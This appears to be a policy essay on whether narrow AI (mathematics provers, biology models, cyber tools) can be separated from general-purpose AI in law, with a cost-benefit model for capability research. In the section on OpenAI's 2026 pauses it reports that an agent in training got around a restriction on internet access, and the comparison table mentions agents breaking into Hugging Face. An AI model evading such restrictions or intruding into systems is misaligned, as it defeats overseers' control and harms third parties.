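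Safeguards also differ. A company that runs a general-purpose model on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, use a second model to block harmful answers, and close suspicious accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their new models would substantially help people with little training. Determined users sometimes get around such measures, but the company can notice and respond.

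Most specialised biology models lack comparable safeguards. Epoch AI surveyed roughly 370 and found safeguards in only about 3 per cent. Academic groups often publish their models for anyone to download, and then cannot monitor use or withdraw them. In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 leading biological tools and placed 13 in their highest category of concern, eight of which were fully open. The ratings are expert judgements of what the tools could contribute to misuse, and nobody has shown that any of them has led to an attack.

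Some developers have tried to make open models safer by leaving certain data out of training. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, its DNA model, without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. This makes the model less useful for vaccine research as well as for weapons, and later work suggests that further training can restore some of the missing knowledge.

Companies that manufacture DNA can add a safeguard outside the model by screening customers and orders, whichever tool produced the sequence. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported that some screening software had missed AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern, and that an update caught most of them. Screening therefore needs regular improvement, and it protects only against users whose DNA supplier screens orders.

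Specialised biology models are a clear example of narrow AI that can be unsafe. They may barely speed up AI development in general, but they are often easier to obtain without controls than the leading general-purpose models.

### Why a general-purpose model reached OpenAI's cyber threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels and sets out when the company must add safeguards. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the Critical level for cyber security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might meet this standard. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level.

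Astra is a general-purpose model, which is unsurprising given what the threshold requires. To find an unknown flaw, a model has to read a large program it has never seen and work out where the programmer's assumptions fail. To exploit the flaw, it has to write code, run it, understand the errors and try again, perhaps for hours. A good software engineer does nearly all of this when fixing a difficult bug. A company that trains a model to do long programming tasks therefore also trains many of the skills an attacker needs, whether or not it intends to.

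Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, saying that it had not trained the model specifically for its cyber abilities and that these came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent work. Anthropic did not publish an experiment that separated these causes, but its claim conflicts with Transformer's expectation that the first large-scale dangers will come from systems that are superhuman in one area and mediocre everywhere else.

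The same skill also helps defenders. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to repairing them. If everyone became equally better at finding flaws, that could therefore favour attackers for a while, because an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw.

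Cyber ability is also harder to restrict when it is part of a general-purpose model. After the August finding, OpenAI required staff to run Astra in more secure research environments, which affected every use of Astra in research, including uses unrelated to hacking. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. Researchers moved to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2 per cent and made up about 85 per cent of the loss. Those figures imply that the total computing power for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2 per cent.

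### How the narrow capabilities compare

In the table, "measured" means someone has published data on the effect, even if only a company's own data. "Argued" means the case rests mainly on reasoning or expert judgement, and "unknown" means neither the data nor the arguments are good enough to support an estimate.

| Capability | Direct benefit | Feedback into AI development | Direct danger | Evidence of transfer |
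|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Measured: solutions to open problems, with little immediate practical use | Argued: small, apart from occasional theory that saves computing power | Argued: low, unless it leads to better attacks on encryption | Measured: gains in science and often code, in small models only |
| Coding | Measured: much more code per engineer, though this overstates the gain | Measured: faster progress at Anthropic, but coding's own share is uncertain | Argued: high, because attackers need many of the same skills | Argued: Anthropic credits coding for some of its models' cyber ability |
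| AI research | Argued: cheaper AI and faster safety research | Measured: about 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic, perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI | Argued: people may lose the ability to check and control new systems | Argued: Anthropic expects the skills to extend to other sciences |
| Protein structure prediction | Measured: predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins | Argued: almost none | Argued: low for prediction, higher for design tools | Unknown: AlphaFold cannot attempt unrelated tasks |
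| Cyber security | Measured: more than 10,000 serious flaws found in a few weeks | Unknown: little evidence separates it from coding | Measured: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026 | Unknown: no published test isolates cyber training in a leading model |

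## Can rules allow narrow AI while restricting general AI?

Several laws and proposals depend on distinguishing narrow AI from general-purpose AI. Their drafters want to allow systems that predict protein shapes or prove theorems, while supervising or halting models that can do many kinds of tasks. Officials need a test to classify each system or project, often before anyone knows what it will be able to do. The existing tests work fairly well for systems that can do only one thing, but badly when a team uses a general-purpose model for a narrow purpose.

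### The European Union's definition

The European Union's AI Act allows general-purpose models but requires the companies that supply them to document the models, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 3, a model is general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The article gives no minimum number of tasks.

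The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a simpler test. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its developers used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, to train it.
- It can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

The Commission singled out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It calls training compute an imperfect proxy for generality, but developers can estimate compute before training starts. An earlier draft set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general-purpose AI guidelines*, the EU's AI Office thought capability tests were still "too immature" to classify models reliably.

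The Commission allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither are models that only play chess, predict the weather, sharpen images or write songs. A smaller model can count as general-purpose if it is good at many tasks. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has been able to fine companies since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

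### A prover and a mathematical language model

A specialised prover such as AlphaProof would probably fall outside the definition. It writes Lean code, which the Commission counts as text, so with enough training compute it would meet both conditions. But it can only prove theorems, so the Commission would presumably treat it like the transcription model.

A language model trained heavily on mathematics is harder to classify. A common estimate of training compute is

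$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens would need about 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the limit. With 2 trillion tokens it would need 8.4 × 10²², just under. The two models might behave almost identically.

The developer of a model above the limit could still argue that it only does mathematics. That argument is difficult to make because, in experiments by Huan, Zhou and their colleagues, models trained on mathematics usually improved at science and often at code. A developer who trained a model only on mathematical text might have a better case, but the Commission has declined to list the tasks that would decide it.

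A company also can't make its general-purpose model legally narrow by training it further on mathematics. The Commission considers it the same model whatever the company does to it after the main training run. The version of Gemini that Google DeepMind prepared for the 2025 Olympiad would therefore normally have the same legal status as the Gemini model it came from.

The rule is looser for those who modify someone else's model. They normally take on a supplier's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original, which means at least 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for an original above 10²³ FLOP. A team can improve a model with much less. LIMO, a 32-billion-parameter model, improved at logic and code after training on 817 mathematics problems. If its solutions averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a twenty-thousandth of that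 minimum.

The definition excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Publishing a model's proofs doesn't obviously count as supplying the model to anyone, so OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model may be exempt. However, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product. Suppliers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, even if training hasn't finished.

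These provisions apply to models, not to the methods used to train them. Publishing a training algorithm such as GRPO creates no duties for the team that publishes it, even if other companies use it to train many general-purpose models.

### Tools without autonomy or generality

Some proposals go much further than the Act and would stop companies from building the most capable general systems. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, revised March 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. The website for Aguirre's project of the same name argues that nobody should build a system with all three until people can guarantee that it is secure. Companies could still build what Aguirre calls "Tool AI".

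The first of his four measures is to track and verify the computing power that AI uses. He also discusses capping it, and Keep The Future Human predicts that companies under a cap would put their resources into smaller, more specialised systems. Caps would then push research towards narrow targets without anybody having to approve each project.

AlphaFold and AlphaProof easily pass Aguirre's test because neither is general. OpenAI's mathematics model is harder to judge because the people who run it decide how much autonomy it has. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI let about 10,000 agents exchange messages and run code. Nearly all the October results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. A regulator who had seen only the October work might have classified the model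 as a tool.

### A treaty that restricts research as well as training

The fullest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development.

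Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they think nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore use compute:

| Training compute | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training, which may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
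| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the treaty | Banned |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10²² FLOP. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for fields such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. Mathematics is not among the named fields, but the body could also exempt any activity it considered safe.

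Limits on training would not be enough, Scher and colleagues argue, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. They cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2$$

years, and anyone could then train such a model without approval.

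The draft therefore also restricts research on training methods that would make general-purpose systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on ways of training models outside monitored buildings. An official division would decide which of this research to monitor and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited research. Research on specific applications, including "scientific discovery", would remain unrestricted as long as it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

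That condition is hard to apply to mathematics. GRPO came from work on a mathematics model, which sounds like permitted scientific research, but it also made other language models cheaper to train. In early 2024 an official would have had to judge whether the saving was large enough to matter. The division could reclassify the work later, but it could not withdraw the method once people had read about it.

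Officials might not notice such work. Suppose a team tests a new algorithm by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens of its own answers. By the estimate above, this takes 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a fiftieth of the amount that requires approval. Generating the answers adds perhaps a third to that total. Scher and colleagues propose using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find prohibited research. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That number would be larger if officials also had to watch mathematicians who train small models.

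The draft also assumes that existing models cannot advance AI research much by themselves. That seemed true in August 2025, so Scher and colleagues mostly leave people free to run those models, but the assumption has become weaker since then. They accept that if models could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control their use as well as their training. METR's evidence that AI assistance is already speeding up Anthropic's progress suggests that models may be close to that level. Inspectors would then have to know whether a running model was proving a theorem or designing a training method.

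### Mathematics during OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed or stopped some of its own work several times in 2026, which shows what kinds of work one company chose to restrict. In July it paused access to an internal model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). In August it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run while smaller experiments continued, according to the statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.

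The new safeguards depended on a model's ability and its use of tools, such as programs it can run or websites it can reach. OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its Sol model. After finding that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it also monitored every other use of Astra with tools. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must stop the training or evaluation (also reported in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI said monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. These rules would apply to a model using tools for mathematics as they would to one using tools for anything else.

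A broader pause followed in September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's decision to pause other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. OpenAI announced the pause by 25 September and released its mathematics results on 6 October.

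Some of the mathematics very probably came before the pause. OpenAI linked the October results to its Navier–Stokes model, which it had started training on 28 August. In September the company said that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. That is consistent with the 28 days between the start of training and the announcement of the pause.

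The dates of the other results cannot be established. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, which OpenAI had expanded because its model had nearly exhausted the existing mathematics tests. If every attempt took three hours, the average for the published results, the evaluation would need 12,000 hours, and 1,000 copies of the model could finish it in half a day. OpenAI could therefore have run it before the pause or in the 11 days after the announcement.

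Work done during the pause might not have needed an exception. In OpenAI's wording, "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. If it applies to all three, the pause covered only work with tools, and a model could still answer a mathematics question in plain text. If it applies only to inference, the pause covered every evaluation, including one on mathematics. Running Lean to check a proof would probably count as tool use either way.

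The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis raises the same question, because OpenAI dates it to 16 October. It isn't clear whether the pause was still in force then, or whether the company had made an exception. The October announcement does not mention the pause, but argues that OpenAI should keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics and other sciences.

A rule limiting a model's tools can make sense for security, since a model that can only write text has fewer ways to attack a website. But the rule does not separate narrow research from general research, because the same model could still work out a better training method in plain text.

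### What inspectors could check

The system is the easiest to check of the three things people call narrow. Inspectors can measure its training compute, see what kind of output it produces and give it tasks from many fields. They would also have to look for latent abilities, because a language model that refuses everything except mathematics may still be able to do other work, and its owner could probably remove the refusals with a little more training. A theorem prover trained from scratch on Lean alone is much more clearly narrow.

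Inspectors can check training code against a list of approved methods, but they can't be sure whether a new method will help general-purpose models. Asking whether the method depends on facts about its field would help, as AlphaFold's triangle updates do and GRPO does not. Governments have restricted mathematical methods before. Scher and colleagues point out that American arms-export rules covered cryptographic techniques until 1996, though they stress that such precedents show only that a restriction is possible, not that it works.

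Purpose is the hardest to check. If a company trains a language model on theorems, its code, data and computing records look much the same whether it wants to prove theorems or improve a product for all its customers, and it may want both. A government could permit training for one purpose and then supervise what the company does with the model, but it would have to keep supervising for as long as anyone uses the model.

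A law that permitted "AI for mathematics" would therefore permit the general-purpose models used for the proofs of autumn 2026. Officials could enforce a narrower law that permitted only systems limited to producing Lean proofs, but it would exclude those models.

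## When is narrow capability research worth doing?

Even if no law can reliably separate narrow from general research, researchers and funders still have to decide which projects to pursue. Forethought writes in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* that when an AI application might affect when advanced AI arrives, the expected benefit of having the application earlier has to outweigh the preparation the world loses because advanced AI also arrives earlier. Forethought expects the effect on timing to be very small for some applications, but thinks it could matter for the automation of research, because automating one field may help to automate another. AI mathematics is an example.

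### A simple model

Suppose a project brings its narrow result forward by d months, compared with what would have happened without the project. It also brings general-purpose AI forward by s × d months, where s is the spillover share. If s is 0.1, a project that produces a theorem prover ten months early brings general-purpose AI forward by one month. Three more quantities describe how much each month is worth:

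- b is the direct benefit of having the narrow result one month earlier.
- a is the benefit to AI safety of having it one month earlier.
- h is the cost of general-purpose AI arriving one month earlier.

The net value of the project is

$$V = d\,(b + a - s h).$$

If h is positive, the project breaks even when the spillover share is

$$s^* = \frac{b+a}{h}.$$

Below this share the project does more good than harm, and above it the reverse.

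As an illustration, let d = 6, b = a = 1 and h = 20. Nobody has measured these quantities. The break-even share is 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1. If s is 0.02, general-purpose AI arrives less than four days early and the project is worth 6 × (2 − 0.4) = 9.6. If s is 0.3, the theorem prover is just as useful, but general-purpose AI arrives almost two months early and the project is worth 6 × (2 − 6) = −24.

People who agree about a project's spillover can still disagree about whether to do the project if they choose different values of h. With the same benefits, the break-even share is 0.4 when h is 5 and 0.02 when h is 100.

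Someone who wants general-purpose AI sooner gives h a negative value. If h is −20, the project is worth 14.4 at the low spillover share and 48 at the high one. The project no longer has a break-even share, because the spillover is now a second benefit. Such a person has no reason to prefer research because it is narrow, and might do better to fund general research directly.

### Is earlier general-purpose AI a cost or a benefit?

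The sign of h depends on how much safer a month of delay would make AI, and on what people lose by waiting. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, which is about 5.2 million a month. Suppose a safe superintelligence would end these deaths at once, and an unsafe one would kill all 8 billion people now alive. For a month's delay to save more lives than it costs, it has to lower the probability of catastrophe by at least

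$$\frac{5.2 \text{ million}}{8 \text{ billion}} = 0.065 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If a month of safety work lowers the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9, the delay saves 8 million lives in expectation, more than the 5.2 million lost by waiting, so h is positive. If it lowers the risk only to 9.99 per cent, the delay saves 0.8 million, and h is negative. This comparison slightly overstates the loss from waiting, because an unsafe superintelligence would not have saved those 5.2 million people either. For anyone who also counts future generations, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify a month's delay.

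In Bostrom's own models of existing people's interests, the best delay is usually less than ten years, and often zero. Launching early makes sense when safety progress is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. The longest delays make sense when the rate of progress is in between. On this view, h is positive if general-purpose AI is on course to arrive before the best date and negative if it is on course to arrive later.

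Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, finds a similar uncertainty about progress as a whole. Whether it is good to bring progress forward depends on whether that also brings forward the end of humanity, and people know very little about this. Ord suggests either learning more about the connection or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. A narrow project with a low spillover share would be one way to do the second.

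### Would somebody else do the work anyway?

Researchers often defend capability research by saying that someone else would soon do it. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a proposal to study the question systematically, presents this as the best argument for safety researchers not to worry much about advancing capabilities, and estimates that holding back would likely delay the work by six months. Its author mostly agrees, after avoiding ambitious capabilities projects and seeing other people carry them out soon afterwards. But the author suspects that the argument is popular partly because researchers want to keep doing their research and see nobody else worrying.

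In the model, the argument is about d. Suppose a prover would have taken three more years if only one team could build it, but a rival is a month behind, so d is 1 instead of 36. With the earlier inputs, the project is worth 1.6 at the low spillover share and −4 at the high one. Both values are much closer to zero than before, but their signs haven't changed. A team therefore can't use a rival's existence to dismiss the harm of its work while claiming full credit for the benefits.

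A small d can still change the decision once we count the money and researchers' time a project uses. If these are worth 5 units, a project that gains only 1.6 is not worth doing, even though its effects are good.

The sign can also change if the narrow result and the spillover are replaceable to different degrees. Let the project bring the narrow result forward by dₙ months and a reusable training method forward by dₘ months, and let s now be the share of the method's lead that carries over to general-purpose AI. Then

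$$V = d_n (b + a) - s\, d_m h.$$

With s = 0.3 and h = 20 again, the project is worth 24 − 6 = 18 if nobody else would obtain the narrow result for 12 months but a rival would publish the method in one month. If a rival would obtain the result in one month but nobody else would find the method for 12 months, the project is worth 2 − 72 = −70.

Whether someone else would soon have found the method is therefore often the more important question. GRPO may have given only a short lead, since another team proposed a similar shortcut in the same month. *A note about differential technological development* suggests that unusual research is less likely than mainstream research to make advanced AI arrive sooner, but that if it did, it would speed up the arrival by more, because nobody else is about to have the same idea. It recommends that both kinds of researcher be careful about what they publish.

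#### Replies to the argument

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, helped to popularise the idea of replaceability and later warned against relying on it. Its original example was a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because another surgeon would have done many of them. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says the example shows that the surgeon's effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller. If replaceability halves a large harm, the remaining harm is still large. The charity apologised for presenting the idea too simply, including as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs.

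It gives several reasons why people are harder to replace than they think. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, and the best candidate may do the job much better than the runner-up. Also, the person who would otherwise have taken the job does something else. If a mathematician turns down a job at a prover start-up, the start-up may hire someone who would otherwise have trained general-purpose models or worked on safety.

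80,000 Hours also gives a moral reason that is not in the model. If a hitman is about to shoot someone, most moral theories that don't judge actions only by their consequences still forbid a bystander from shooting the victim first.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, responds that people who find an idea obvious overestimate how quickly others will discover it. Step-by-step prompting, for example, took a few years to spread beyond a small group of people around the text game AI Dungeon.

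This reply was stronger before ChatGPT, when few companies were looking for such improvements. Some observers think safety researchers were hard to replace then because they were a large share of the few people who took human-level AI seriously. Many more researchers now look for the same ideas, so finding an obvious one probably gives a shorter lead.

Conjecture also argues that AI progress is roughly exponential for a long time, so a small early step can bring a catastrophe forward significantly. An exponential does enlarge the gap in capability, but it need not enlarge the gap in time. If capability doubles every year, a project that raises it by 5 per cent puts the whole curve ahead by

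$$\log_2 1.05 = 0.07 \text{ years},$$

or about 26 days. Ten years later the difference in capability is about a thousand times as large, but AI is still only 26 days ahead of where it would have been. The lead in time grows only if the early step also makes later progress faster, for instance by attracting investors.

Conjecture also argues that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher ignores their own, which is harder to answer than its other points. If each of 100 groups brought general-purpose AI forward by three days, it would arrive almost ten months early.

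Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises for students a 1975 paper in which the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of reasoning. In his example, 100 villagers each have 100 beans for lunch, and 100 bandits each take one bean from every plate. The villagers lose their entire lunches, although none of them would miss a single bean. Glover assigns each bandit an equal share of the total harm, or one whole lunch.

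The example fits research only where the accelerations add up. If two groups are about to publish the same method in the same month, stopping one of them changes very little. Glover accepts that, if only consequences count, an action with no effect at all on the outcome isn't wrong.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

Informed people can reach very different estimates of these effects, as a debate about ChatGPT shows. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's judgements of the model's answers. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI as a step towards safer AI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) against the charge that it had sped up AI.

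A critic in the comments estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF. He called replaceability a "huge correction term" and said it would be more reasonable to ask how much money had been invested earlier than it otherwise would have been, and how much earlier.

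The two mostly agreed about the money. The critic believed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano accepted. But Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly to general-purpose AI. If h is 20 per month, the lowest estimate implies a loss of about 5 and the highest a loss of about 74.

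They also disagreed about who would have replaced the safety researchers. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, and said Schulman would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would help to commercialise AI. This is a good objection, because a researcher who claims that work would happen anyway has to point to somebody who would do it even after hearing the argument against it.

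### What makes a project better or worse

Teams close to the leading companies tend to have a short lead and a high spillover share, because several rivals are usually pursuing the same result and whatever the team learns can go into a leading model within weeks. A university group in a neglected branch of mathematics is more likely to produce something nobody else would have for years, and its work is less useful to a company that trains large models.

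The spillover share is also usually lower for a prover trained from scratch on Lean than for a general-purpose model, which may get better at science or code too.

Publishing usually increases both the benefits and the spillover. Publishing is worthwhile if it increases b + a by more than h times the increase in s. The table gives invented values, with h = 20, for a team that has proved some theorems with a new training method.

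| What the team publishes | b + a | s | Net value per month of lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except an announcement | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| The proofs | 1.8 | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| The proofs and the training method | 2.0 | 0.10 | 0.0 |

In this example the team should publish the proofs and keep the method private, because other mathematicians can check a Lean proof without knowing how a model found it. Secrecy reduces spillover less at a large AI company, which can use a private method in all its own products.

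A race between companies raises h if they respond to faster progress by releasing models sooner and testing them less. It may also raise s, because a rival may respond to an impressive result by speeding up its own work. If governments halted the training of more powerful models, a new method couldn't speed up their development during the halt, though companies could use it afterwards. A limit on computing power alone might make new methods matter more, because getting more ability out of the same computing power would be one of the few ways left to make models more capable.

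The harm from an earlier arrival also depends on which months of safety work are lost. Some safety researchers expect most useful safety work to happen when AI systems are nearly dangerous, because people can then study realistic failures. They think losing a week in 2018 did little harm, since few people were working on the problem. But if safety depends on ideas that take decades to mature, as *A note about differential technological development* argues, an early week can be as valuable as a late one.

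Finally, a is zero if no safety researcher uses the result, which would halve the break-even share in the first example from 0.1 to 0.05. Even if researchers do use it, that may not be enough. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development* doubts that every company and government would adopt a method for aligning AI just because someone had found it.

### Three projects compared

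We can use the model to compare three mathematics projects, though all the inputs are guesses. In the first, a university group writes Lean definitions and proofs for a branch of mathematics that the existing library doesn't cover. In the second, a start-up trains a theorem prover and sells it to companies that need reliable software. In the third, a frontier company (one that builds the most capable general-purpose models) adds a large set of mathematics problems to the training of its main model.

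| Project | d | b | a | s | Break-even s if h = 20 | Value if h = 20 | Value if h = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University Lean library | 12 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 7.2 | 12 |
| Start-up's prover | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 2 | 10 |
| Frontier company's training | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | −14 | 26 |

The library has the smallest benefit per month because few people will use it, but the group's work would make it available much sooner because hardly anyone else is paid to write it. The library would do more harm than good only if it brought general-purpose AI forward by more than about 15 days. That seems unlikely for one library, given how much other training material companies have. The group could lose this advantage by also publishing a new way of training models on the library.

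The start-up's value is close to zero and could easily be positive or negative. With these inputs, it would be zero if the start-up brought general-purpose AI forward by nine days. If the start-up trained a general-purpose model instead of a specialised prover and published its method, s might be 0.15, and the value would fall from 2 to −6. Its investors could also push it towards a broader product after a few years, so a funder who cares about spillover should look at the company's plans as well as its first system.

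The frontier company offers the greatest benefit per month, because millions of people may use the improved model. Its lead is short, since its rivals are doing similar work, and its spillover share is high, since it is deliberately improving a general-purpose model. The value of s is especially uncertain here. If the model has already learned from code and science most of what it could learn from mathematics, s could be 0.1, and the project would be worth 2 instead of −14.

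The ranking of the three projects depends on h. At h = 5, all three are worthwhile and the library still ranks first. For someone who wants general-purpose AI sooner, the company's project is the best by a wide margin, because the contribution to general-purpose AI that made it rank last now counts in its favor.

### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is uncertainty about s and h. Suppose that in the first example s is either 0.02 or 0.3, and nobody knows which. The project is worth doing on average if the chance of the high value is below about 29 per cent. A team that estimates the chance at 20 per cent should go ahead, even though there is a one-in-five chance that the harm exceeds the benefit of success.

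Using average values of s and h can mislead if the two tend to be high together. This is plausible, because if mathematical training turns out to be a quick route to general reasoning, advanced AI may also arrive while the world is badly prepared. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that s = 0.02 and h = 10, and a 25 per cent chance that s = 0.3 and h = 50. Putting the averages, 0.09 and 20, into the formula gives a net value of +1.2, but calculating each case separately and then averaging the results gives −11.4. Most of the expected harm comes from the less likely case, so a team that plans only for the typical case will miss it.

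The model also gives every month equal value, although a delay might matter only if it lets a particular piece of safety work finish in time. It has no term for direct danger, and it would need one to assess a biological design tool. The modeled effect on general-purpose AI is proportional to the project's lead, but a famous result might start a race even if a rival was only a week behind.

People who use the model can choose inputs that favour their own work. Conjecture expects this to happen often, because capability research brings money and prestige, and because any group can go ahead without asking the others. It therefore wants an overwhelming case for advancing capabilities before anyone does so. That standard would stop many harmful projects, but it would also stop the Lean library if it were applied to everything with some spillover. A funder could apply it only to projects whose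 spillover share could be high, and ask someone with no stake in the project to estimate that share.

Uncertainty might also be a reason to start small and learn more. *When is AI safety research harmful*, an essay on similar trade-offs in safety work, recommends continuing research of uncertain value because a programme is much easier to stop than to start. A commenter on the essay thinks stopping is often harder than starting, since people resist ending work they are paid to do, especially if outsiders can't judge it. A fixed grant would partly avoid this problem. For example, a funder could agree in advance how much improvement on unrelated tasks would end the project, then pay for six months of training on mathematics and test the model on those tasks.
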